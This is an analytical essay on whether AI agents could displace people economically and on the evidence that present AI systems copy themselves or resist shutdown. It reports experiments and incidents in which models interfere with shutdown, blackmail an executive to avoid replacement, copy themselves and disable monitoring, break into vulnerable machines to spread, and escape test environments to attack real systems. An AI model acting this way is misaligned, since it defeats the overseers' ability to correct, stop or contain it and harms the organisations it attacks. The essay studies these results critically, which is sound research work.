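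### Comparative advantage, ownership and law

Economists have a standard reason to think people would still have work. Even if agents are better at everything, both sides gain when each does what it is relatively best at. Suppose that in an hour an agent can write 20 reports or cook 10 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The agent gives up two reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report, so the person should cook.

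This guarantees that the person has something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. The agent could cook the person's two meals in 12 minutes. If anyone can run another agent for $2 an hour, those 12 minutes cost 40 cents, and nobody will pay the person more than that for an hour of cooking. The argument works much better if agents are scarce. If nobody can make more of them, and each report sells for $10, an agent's hour is worth $200 and the person could earn up to $40 an hour. A shortage of chips or electricity could therefore protect wages for some time, but not once agents are easy to copy.

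People could also live on what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but points out that some people will still own capital that earns a significant income. At a 5 per cent return, a person would need about $128,000 to live on $17.50 a day, the second row of the living-cost table, and about $356,000 to live on $48.75, the third row. Many people have far less. The paper expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital, which implies that a few people would stay rich and the rest would depend on them or on the state.

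Owners also need to keep control of their property. A worker who loses her savings can earn them back, but someone who can't earn a wage depends entirely on courts and police to protect what she has. Even secure ownership may not bring much control. Korinek treats large technology companies as early examples of artificial agents, partly because they accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited rights to direct them.

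Governments could respond with laws. Korinek suggests guaranteeing everyone a subsistence income, reserving some property for people, or steering technology to help them. He told the Darden School of Business that technological progress could in principle make everybody better off, so the obstacle is political. A law against machines owning property would meet the first condition of his Iron Law.

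*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes almost the opposite, a legal form for AI agents called the "A-corp". It responds to the objection that this would hasten human disempowerment by arguing that AI will become a larger part of the economy in any case. I think this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the size of AI's contribution doesn't determine who receives the income. If an A-corp can keep its earnings and spend them on more copies, it could become one of the machine owners in Korinek's model.

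Legal protection would be weak if agents could move to countries that taxed them less, if they operated where no government could find them, or if governments no longer had a reason to protect their citizens.

### When institutions stop needing people

Governments and companies depend on people to pay taxes, do the work and buy what they produce. This gives people influence even between elections, since a government that ruins its workers loses tax revenue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this influence without any AI suddenly seizing power. The economy, culture and the state would have less need to serve human interests as AI replaces the human labour and thinking they rely on.

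The changes could reinforce each other. If a company replaces workers with agents, the government gets more of its revenue from the company and less from the workers. The government then listens more to the company, which asks for fewer restrictions on agents. Meanwhile, agents write much of what people read about the issue. Each step can make sense to the person who takes it, and none requires an agent that seeks power.

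*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil needs productive citizens less, so it has less incentive to look after them. The paper argues for taxing AI before governments reach a similar position. It overstates the comparison, however, when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens but gives them very little say in government, so it is a better example of how people can keep an income after losing influence, or without ever having had it.

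A city council might lose control of its own budget in a similar way. Councillors ask an agent to draft the budget because it finds savings that their staff miss. Councillors who overrule it make expensive mistakes and lose their seats. The staff who used to draft budgets retire. Ten years later, the councillors still vote on every budget, but nobody can write an alternative.

This would not yet be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of effective influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. The council could still hire and train new staff, though this would be expensive. By this definition, evidence that councils use more automation isn't enough to show that people are becoming permanently disempowered. We would also need to know whether the councils could still stop using it.

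*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the general scenario worth considering but not convincing. If people own the agents and the agents do what their owners want, it is hard to see how everyone would lose power, rather than everyone except the owners. The British monarchy is a partial counterexample, since officials collect taxes in the King's name but he has no real say in how the government spends them. However, the monarchy did not lose its power unnoticed, as Charles I was executed and James II was deposed in the struggles that led to this arrangement.

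In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues leave out this kind of conflict. In these accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, form coalitions and demand new policies, possibly well before AI is capable enough to replace them. People act on what they expect to happen, and a bank can fail because customers who fear its failure withdraw their money. Expectations about AI could similarly cause social upheaval before the technology does.

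Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth decline unlikely, but its effect depends on when it comes. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Clerks who refuse to work alongside agents have some bargaining power while the agents still make mistakes that only clerks can fix, and almost none once the agents can run the office alone. After that, protesters would have to rely on votes, property or force. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most plausible if people don't notice the problem until they have lost most of their economic importance.

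### What survival and reproduction goals would add

The clerk's pay would fall even if the agent were an ordinary program that the firm switched off every evening. The council could likewise lose its ability to write a budget by relying on an agent that only answered its questions. Cheap automation and competition among employers or politicians are enough to cause both losses. These pressures would also give organizations more reason to adopt agents that are hard to remove, as Hendrycks expects companies to do.

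Agents could also crowd out human activity by taking resources by force. An agent that works cheaply within one budget has no reason to seize land, but an agent with an open-ended goal might. Survival, reproduction and calculating pi are all open-ended goals, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem applies equally to all three.

Korinek's equations are the same whether agents multiply because they want to or because their owners keep buying more, but the difference affects who ends up with the wealth. Suppose agents own 1 per cent of all capital, people own the rest, and both earn 5 per cent a year. People spend three-fifths of their return on living, so their capital grows by 2 per cent a year. Agents that want only to multiply put everything they earn into more agents, so their capital grows by 5 per cent. They would own half of all capital after about 159 years, even though people had grown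 richer the whole time. Agents could then outbid people for land.

Agents could not crowd out human activity if the law gave their earnings to people who spent them. A company whose managers reinvested every dollar could have the same effect without any agent that wanted to reproduce. A reproduction goal matters more if agents can choose what to do with the money, because an owner may eventually decide that the company is big enough, while an agent with that goal never would.

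A survival goal would matter most when people tried to reverse automation. Suppose a city council decided to train new staff to take over budgeting from an agent. If the agent's only goal was to produce good budgets, it might help teach them, but a goal of staying in operation would give it a reason to keep them from learning enough to replace it.

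## Do present AI systems try to preserve or copy themselves?

Researchers have tested how existing AI agents behave when someone plans to replace them or switch them off. Most of these agents run on language models such as Claude and GPT, which companies connect to tools for running code, reading email or browsing the web.

A headline that an AI "copied itself" could mean that it was able to, that it did so on instruction, or that it did so unasked. If a cleaning robot loads its program onto a second robot because its owner told it to, we learn only that it can carry out the instruction. If it does so unasked, we might learn something about its goals, though it could have a reason other than survival or reproduction, such as getting the floor clean sooner.

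### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

To copy itself, a language-model agent has to transfer its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its harness (the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools) to another machine, then get both running there.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai asked two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that the Meta model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and the Alibaba model in nine, and stresses that both were following instructions.

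Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan then ran a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They gave 32 models access to a second machine and told them to replicate, without explaining how. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran independently of the original and answered requests. Eleven models managed this. The success rate rose with size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough estimates because each model had only ten trials, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

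The researchers mostly chose models that anyone can download, because such a model can copy its own weights. An agent that uses GPT over the internet can copy its harness, but the original and the copy would both stop working if OpenAI switched off its servers.

RepliBench (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a test suite from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining money and computers, extracting weights, starting copies and keeping them running. The models of the time passed many of the tasks, but Black, Stickland and colleagues concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication. AISI reports that the models did well at tasks such as using a cloud computing company's website, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air,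 Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a generous measure, because a 7 per cent chance of success per attempt is enough to meet it.

By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two newer models had success rates above 60 per cent on its replication tests. AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

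### Breaking in first

The Fudan agents already had access to the second machine, and RepliBench tested each step separately. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, combined the steps. They gave an agent a single prompt to break into another machine, copy a model and its harness there, and start them. They made the break-in easy by giving the target machine one simple flaw and no further defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

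| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate, ignoring refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
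| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out only nine months after Opus 4, which was released in May 2025. The published rates exclude refusals. That makes sense for measuring ability, but refusals matter when asking whether models copy themselves when told to, and GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model refused more than half the time. The prompts also gave different purposes for the task, such as a competition, a security test or research, so the refusal rates apply to that mix of prompts.

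The Claude and GPT models installed a copy of Qwen, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, on the other machine. They did not copy themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and some of their copies then broke into further machines.

In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had prepared all three targets and arranged for each copy to find the next target. Such a chain is therefore possible, but most attempts would probably fail. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs against the first target, 9 per cent against the second and 6 per cent against the third, with the later runs starting from working copies. At those rates, about one chain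 in a thousand would reach all three targets.

For the number of copies to grow, each one has to produce more than one new copy on average before somebody removes it. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *k* is the number of machines a copy tries, growth requires

$$pk > 1$$

At a 6 per cent success rate, a copy would have to try about 17 machines on average to succeed once, and at 81 per cent about 1.2. But every machine in the experiment had a flaw that was easy to exploit and at least one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. If only one machine in a thousand had both, the averages would rise to roughly 17,000 and 1,200.

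Agents can also combine breaking into computers with taking their computing power. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a prototype from the University of Toronto and other institutions that runs its language model on the processors of the computers it infects, and uses the model to work out how to infect more. Its developers designed it to do this. Experts interviewed for Live Science's article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about agents getting out of control on their own.

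### Small models on cheap devices

If self-replicating agents could run only on data-centre processors, data-centre owners could find and disconnect the machines running them. In a report dated 12 October 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, considers whether smaller models could spread across household devices instead. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three main experiments.

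In a test of computing power, researchers linked 15 unbranded Android TV boxes, priced at about $55 each, and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that speed, an agent would need about three days to write 100,000 tokens, which a long task could easily require.

Another paper tested whether a small model could set up the software needed to run a model on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, from small developer boards to Macs.

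The last experiment used a closed network of eight simulated Android devices without passwords. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. However, GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on the devices. No other open model that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

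The only model that could organise the spread was too large for the devices, although smaller models might fit on them. Anthropic thinks small models could match GLM-5.2 before 2027 if they keep improving as fast as they have so far. It based its estimate of how far such a worm could spread on one type of device and one earlier botnet, Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that infected more than two million of them. Anthropic's researchers call this estimate rough, according to the AFP report in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). They expect such a worm to be slow. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the results.

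Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports another test in which copies inherited notes from earlier attempts. Success rates rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as high as 84 per cent in later ones. Accumulated experience could account for the whole improvement without selection. But if different copies passed on different notes, and those with better notes spread further, the copies would also evolve.

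Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as finding "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the report. He said that running a small model on cheap TVs doesn't amount to a security crisis. In Bonifacic's *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (2026), the botnet researcher Michael Bailey disputes the label "self-replicating" and points out that the break-in step was trivial. Both objections are fair criticisms of the experiments, in which no model small enough to fit on a TV box copied itself from one box to another unaided. They apply less to Anthropic's forecast, which depends on how quickly small models improve. The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as expecting a future "awash with agents", some of them outside human control, and as describing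 this as a prediction that goes beyond its experiments.

### What nobody has shown outside a laboratory

A replicator outside an experiment would have to find suitable machines without help, get past defences that nobody had weakened for it, and copy its own weights. It would also have to buy or take enough computing power and keep its copies running for weeks while people tried to remove them. Each experiment so far has left out several of these steps. Anthropic says it has not yet seen a complete rogue replicator.

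Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies by whether they measure what they claim to, how completely they cover it, and whether the results would carry over to real use. They call the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because, of the two relevant studies, one supports it and the other counts against it. Their review covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it predates the jump in Palisade's results. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The reviewers add that for the most dangerous abilities, no study may ever do so, since researchers can't responsibly release a self-replicating system to see how far it gets.

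An agent might spread more easily without copying the model's weights. A post on the Alignment Forum, *personality self replicators*, points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of small text files, of about 50 kilobytes, that tell a language model how to behave. The weights of a model with 27 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 54 gigabytes, about a million times as much. Such an agent could copy its text to another computer and connect to the same commercial model. The copy would keep the agent's instructions and memories, but it would run only while the model's owner kept serving it and somebody paid for it.

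### Agents with orders to earn and reproduce

Some developers want their agents to pay that bill themselves. One project, Spore.fun, gave language-model agents cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts. Each agent had to launch a token, a small cryptocurrency of its own, and could breed new agents only if the token succeeded. Agents that failed were supposed to die. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) follows the agents and their lines of descent, and compares the project with Tierra and Avida. It leaves open whether a population living among real people and markets could keep evolving for longer than those closed simulations did.

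Agents in the project launched tokens and produced offspring. But the project's rules required both, so this is evidence that the agents followed the rules, not that they wanted descendants. The agents also depended on people choosing to buy the tokens.

The makers of Conway's Automaton, which appeared in February 2026, make broader claims. They describe an agent that pays for its own computing, switches to a cheaper model when money is short, stops when it has none left, and can fund copies of itself. This description of the design doesn't establish whether any automaton has supported itself for long. A growing balance wouldn't establish that either. Suppose an automaton spends $5 a day on computing, earns $3 from customers and receives $4 in donations from enthusiasts. It gains $2 a day and could eventually pay for a copy, although its work doesn't cover its costs. To show that it was self-sufficient,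 its makers would have to publish accounts that list customer payments and donations separately.

If agents reproduce according to their income, selection will favour whatever brings in money. For an agent that sells a token, that may be publicity more than useful work. Some projects may not work at all. *personality self replicators* describes one, Moltbunker, as likely to be a cryptocurrency scam, but says a working project of this kind could plausibly appear within a year.

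### Agents that interfere with their own shutdown

The best-known tests of unprompted self-preservation come from Palisade, which gave models from several companies a series of basic maths problems in 2025. According to Clark, a warning appeared after the third problem that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it. When Palisade told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 out of 100 runs. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied.

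Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied in July 2025 that the instructions conflicted. The model had to solve all the problems but also accept a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems, the models they tested stopped interfering with it.

Palisade then ran a much larger study with clearer wording. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), it included more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and resistance reached 97 per cent even when models were explicitly told not to interfere. Gemini models had almost always complied in the earlier trials, but Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted in this study. Chin reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in most models, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. Palisade repeated the test with a robot in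 December 2025 and found that the robot still sometimes resisted after being told to allow the shutdown.

### Blackmail, copying and abandoned treasure

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) gave 16 models from different companies an ordinary job at a fictional firm, with access to company email. In one scenario, as Chin describes it, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals, and said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

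Apollo Research, another testing group, published results for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. It gave o1 a strongly worded goal, then let it find messages suggesting that a new model would soon replace it. In about 2 per cent of tests, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement. In about 5 per cent, it tried to disable the system monitoring it. Without the strong wording, that figure fell below 1 per cent. Apollo presented these as tests of whether o1 could recognise such a strategy, not of how often it would use one.

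An AI system might also copy itself as part of its job. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they controlled a cluster of computers. An engineer would also start more copies of an overloaded service. Pan and colleagues, however, report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found out that people intended to shut it down and successfully copied itself without being told to. They interpret this as a step towards the agent's long-term goal.

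Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents into a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The agents used up energy, died when it ran out, and could gather, share, attack or reproduce. The researchers did not tell them to survive. When food was plentiful, the agents shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, the attack rate among the strongest models rose above 80 per cent. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly zone, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent as many gave up the task to avoid dying.

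### Why they do it

There are at least four possible explanations when an AI system acts to preserve or copy itself. One is that it has a stable preference to survive. Under each of the other three, a particular change to the experiment should stop the behaviour, whereas a system with a stable preference to survive should continue it despite all of those changes.

| Explanation | What should make the behaviour disappear |
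|---|---|
| The agent wants to finish its task | A finished task, or a successor that will finish it |
| The instructions are unclear | A clear rule that shutdown comes first |
| The agent imitates stories about machines | Different stories in its training, or a situation unlike any story |
| The agent has a stable preference to survive | None of these changes |

Palisade's maths experiments are consistent with models resisting shutdown to finish their task, because problems remained when the shutdown warning appeared. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that researchers have discussed shutdown resistance as instrumental convergence, not as evidence of self-awareness. Chin adds that models may learn to get round obstacles, including instructions, because developers often reward them during training for correct answers to maths and coding problems.

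However, some results don't fit the explanation that models resist shutdown only to finish their tasks. Palisade found that models resisted more when told they would never run again, although this didn't change how many problems were left to solve. In Anthropic's study, the threat of replacement alone could lead a model to behave harmfully, even if its goal didn't conflict with the company's. The agents that gave up the treasure failed at their task in order to stay alive. A more direct test would show the shutdown warning only after the model had solved the last problem, like watching the cleaning robot once the floor is clean.

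The effect of unclear instructions is easiest to see in o3, whose cases of interference fell from 79 to 7 after one instruction was added. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment is strong evidence that ambiguity explains most of what those particular models did. Ambiguity doesn't explain why Grok 4 kept interfering after Palisade had made the priority clear. Nor does it explain all of the blackmail, which became less frequent but didn't stop when the models were told not to do it. But a model that ignores a clear instruction may be giving too much weight to its task rather than trying to survive.

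There is good evidence that models can learn from text to speak in favor of their own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained on examples in which an AI valued its continued operation. In one example, the AI was asked "Are you alive?" It answered that it was not biologically alive, then explained what would be lost if it were shut down. The trained model later played a university help-desk assistant whose accounts were moving to a new system. It argued for its own continuation strongly enough to score 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, but it did not refuse the change or deceive anyone. The examples that gave the AI a personal stake had the strongest effect.

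Stories can also discourage self-preservation. Chin reports that Anthropic reduced blackmail in its test from 65 to 19 per cent by training Claude on safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AIs. This doesn't isolate the effect of the fiction, but it fits the idea that models learn how a threatened machine behaves partly from their training text. The blackmail scenario, with its affair and its deadline, resembles a television plot. Masumori and Ikegami's agents were in an environment much like a video game, where players normally try to stay alive without being told to.

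Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the scenario as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This suggests that Claude wasn't just playing along with the experimenters, but it doesn't rule out imitation, since a model can repeat a pattern from fiction without believing that its own situation is fictional. It also makes low rates of such behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

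A stable preference to survive should show up across different tasks and wordings, and even when it makes the agent worse at its job. A study by Migliarini and colleagues (2026), which *Existential Indifference* summarises, comes closest to testing this. A model had to decide whether to replace one piece of software with another. Sometimes the prompt told it that it was the current version, and sometimes that it was the candidate to replace it. Suppose a new cleaning program works 10 per cent better but takes a day to install. An impartial judge would give the same answer in either role. Models with a self-preservation bias invented costs of switching when told they were the current version, and dismissed equivalent costs when told they were the candidate.

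This rules out general caution about new software, which would favour the current version in both cases. It doesn't show that a model has a goal of preserving its own weights, because the prompt told the model which program it was. Arguing for whichever role the prompt assigned would produce the same pattern.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a study by Potter and colleagues in which models acted to preserve a different model. A preference for one's own survival wouldn't predict that, but loyalty among machines might. The paper also cites Perez and colleagues (2023), who found that larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Those were answers to questionnaires, so they are weaker evidence than actions. In the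 paper's own experiment, a small model chooses between "keep" and "stop", but the paper cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't demonstrate a motive.

The results of the experiments described here can all be explained without a stable preference for survival, though none of them rules out such a preference in every model. Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence's quality, not a probability. In the studies they reviewed, the models may have been role-playing or following instructions. Results differ greatly between developers' models, which suggests that particular training choices matter more than anything all language models have in common.

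Chin is less reassured by the fall in blackmail. After recent Claude models' blackmail rates fell to zero or close to it on the original test, Anthropic found other problems, including tampering with code, helping a user commit fraud, and altering transcripts in ways that could bias later decisions. Chin takes these as signs that the same motive, to defend a goal or overcome an obstacle, will appear in other forms. That may be true of the altered transcripts, but helping a user commit fraud does nothing to keep Claude running, and excessive helpfulness explains it at least as well.

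### Attacks on real systems

In three cases in 2026, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained access to the systems of real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the connection open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The models were carrying out the assigned task, and nothing in this account suggests that they were trying to survive.

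Live Science also mentions an agent linked to Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money, so this looks more like the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted. An agent might do this to pay for its own survival, or only because it had learned that money is useful.

In a larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. AFP describes the agents as apparently looking for the test's answers, while METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how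 the program that scored them worked.

Both accounts describe agents pursuing a score. An agent that wanted above all to keep existing would have had little reason to study the scorer, unless it expected a poor score to get it retrained or replaced.

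## What could agents that must survive teach us about cognition?

Most developers want less of the behaviour described in the previous section, but some researchers in neuroscience and robotics want to build agents that must maintain themselves to survive, because they think minds like ours depend on this need. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that AI researchers treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They would give a machine self-preservation as its own overriding goal, modelled on homeostasis. They expect such machines to have something equivalent to feelings, to work better across a range of environments, and to help scientists investigate consciousness.

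The case for building these agents combines four claims: an agent needs something at stake to be fully competent, to find meaning in anything, to feel, and to care about others. The claims are independent. For example, monitoring its own wear might make a cleaning robot better at its job without making it feel anything.

### Does an agent learn better with something to lose?

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested the claim about competence on a small neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. A network's learning rate sets how much it changes after each example. If the rate is too low, the network can't keep up with a changing world, and if it is too high, new examples wipe out what it learned from old ones. Every hundred images, this network could "ingest" the current digit, which raised its learning rate if it classified the digit as a 5 or higher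 and lowered the rate otherwise. It first compared the new rate with the old one on a simulated version of itself, using up to a hundred recent images, and changed its rate only if that improved its accuracy.

The researchers then changed the environment by swapping the labels of two digits, so that every 0 became a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". A network with a fixed learning rate did best with no swaps and kept a small lead up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or about one every hundred images, the fixed-rate network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating network kept learning. When stable and unstable periods alternated, the self-regulating network had the best average accuracy, although it hardly lowered its learning rate again when stability returned.

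A network in a changing world benefits from adjusting its learning rate, but it is less clear that vulnerability contributes to this benefit. The comparison networks had either a fixed rate or one that drifted randomly. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods such as ADAM, which adjust the size of learning steps automatically. A fairer comparison would be a network that tests a higher and a lower rate every hundred images and keeps the better one, without ingesting any digits. It would have all the advantages of the self-regulating network and could speed up its learning without waiting for a high digit. In the published pseudocode, the rate changes according to how the network classifies the digit, so misreading a digit doesn't expose the network to an effect it failed to predict.

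Other experiments replace reward with survival. In the simplest experiment in *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021), a row of 32 cells holds small neural networks, each of which has to balance a pole on a moving cart. A network dies when its pole tips too far. Until then, it has a chance at every step of placing a slightly mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. There is no score, but networks that live longer leave more copies. The first 200 networks lived for about 100 steps on average. Around the 225th, the average jumped to 1,500 steps, and after the 300th a network appeared that never dropped its pole and whose copies soon filled the row.

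Survival alone didn't always produce what most people would call playing the game. In Pong, where a network died if it let the ball past, one network found a paddle position that made the computer opponent return the ball to the same spot forever. In Space Invaders, where the game ended when the last alien died, a network shot every alien but one and then kept dodging its fire. These networks behaved much like the robot with an open-ended goal that just sits on its dock.

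The networks did more once Schmidgall and Hays made them earn energy. In the tank game BattleZone, networks that had to destroy enemy tanks to stay alive destroyed a median of 102 per game, comparable with many of the best published results, though several other programs did better. Without the energy requirement, the networks drove around avoiding the enemy. So the researchers had kept an objective but moved it from the reward into the rules for how networks gain energy and what kills them.

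The same is true of Avida, the system in which some organisms evolved to play dead. Schmidgall and Hays cite Avida experiments by Lenski and colleagues, in which organisms evolved the ability to solve logic puzzles, as evidence that digital evolution is creative. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes a version with nine logic functions. The organisms have only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. NOT takes one NAND, AND takes two and OR takes three, so organisms can build harder functions out of easier ones. But *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that researchers choose which tasks earn extra processor time, which lets an organism copy itself faster.

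Language models trained without survival stakes are now far more capable than these networks. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no battery to charge or body to repair, broke into another computer and set up a working AI model there in most of Palisade's runs. Survival stakes therefore aren't needed for programming or for finding a way through an unfamiliar computer system. They might still help a machine that has to work for years where nobody can repair or retrain it. The digit experiment suggests that such a machine should track how well it is learning, though it could do so without being able to die.

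### Does meaning depend on reproduction?

A capable program may still not understand the words it uses. A cleaning robot's program might contain the word "stairs" and stop the robot at the top of a staircase, even though only the programmer knows what the word refers to. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem. A camera gives the word a causal link to real stairs. *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents* (van Hateren, 2015) argues that such a link isn't enough, because people's words can also refer to abstractions, such as danger, and to things that don't exist, such as unicorns.

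Van Hateren's theory starts with an organism's true fitness, which he defines as its expected rate of reproduction in its present condition and surroundings. Fitness falls when food is scarce, recovers when food returns, and drops to zero at death. The organism can't observe this rate directly, but it can form an estimate from things it can detect, such as hunger, injury or the smell of a predator. The estimate need not be a number stored in one place. It controls how much the organism changes at random, either in its own behaviour or in what it passes on:

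$$\text{variance of random change} \propto \frac{1}{f_{\text{est}}}$$

Here *f*ₑₛₜ is the estimate of fitness. Van Hateren uses this as a rough form and leaves the exact relationship to evolution.

Suppose that cleaning robots could build copies of themselves. A robot that expects to make two copies a month has little reason to change. One that expects to make only 0.1 should make random changes with twenty times the variance, because carrying on as before will probably end its line. Most random changes will make things worse, but a rare success can make up for many failures. If a hundred failing robots carry on unchanged and their numbers shrink by 10 per cent a month, 48 will be left after seven months. If they all change at random, 99 might die out immediately, but if the last one finds a way to double its numbers every month, it will have 128 descendants by then. This applies only to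 changes whose effects the robot can't foresee. If it already knows how to improve its situation, it should do so.

The robot produces the estimate internally, so it need not match the robot's true fitness. But robots whose estimates were unrelated to their fitness would change at the wrong times, and their lines would probably die out. According to van Hateren, this makes the estimate *about* fitness.

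The parts of the estimate are also about something. If a robot's estimate falls when it detects stairs, and stairs do threaten its future, then the internal signal triggered by stairs is about stairs. If the estimate also falls at the sound of thunder, which is harmless indoors, the robot is wrongly treating thunder as a danger. Social agents can combine such signals into broader symbols, such as one for danger in general, and communication makes different agents' symbols more similar.

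Van Hateren sees compelling reasons not to build such agents. They would have to gather materials and energy and reproduce on their own. Occasionally their numbers would grow exponentially, which he calls a plague, and at other times they would die out in waves. They would compete with living things, including people, and their goal of fast reproduction would be unrelated to what people want.

Designers might try a safer substitute, such as an estimate of the robot's speed, so that a slow robot would change a lot and a fast one very little. However, fast robots would still have to multiply for their success to last. If they multiply on their own, which robots persist depends on reproduction, and an estimate of speed doesn't measure that. If people make the copies, van Hateren regards the robots' goals and symbols as borrowed from people.

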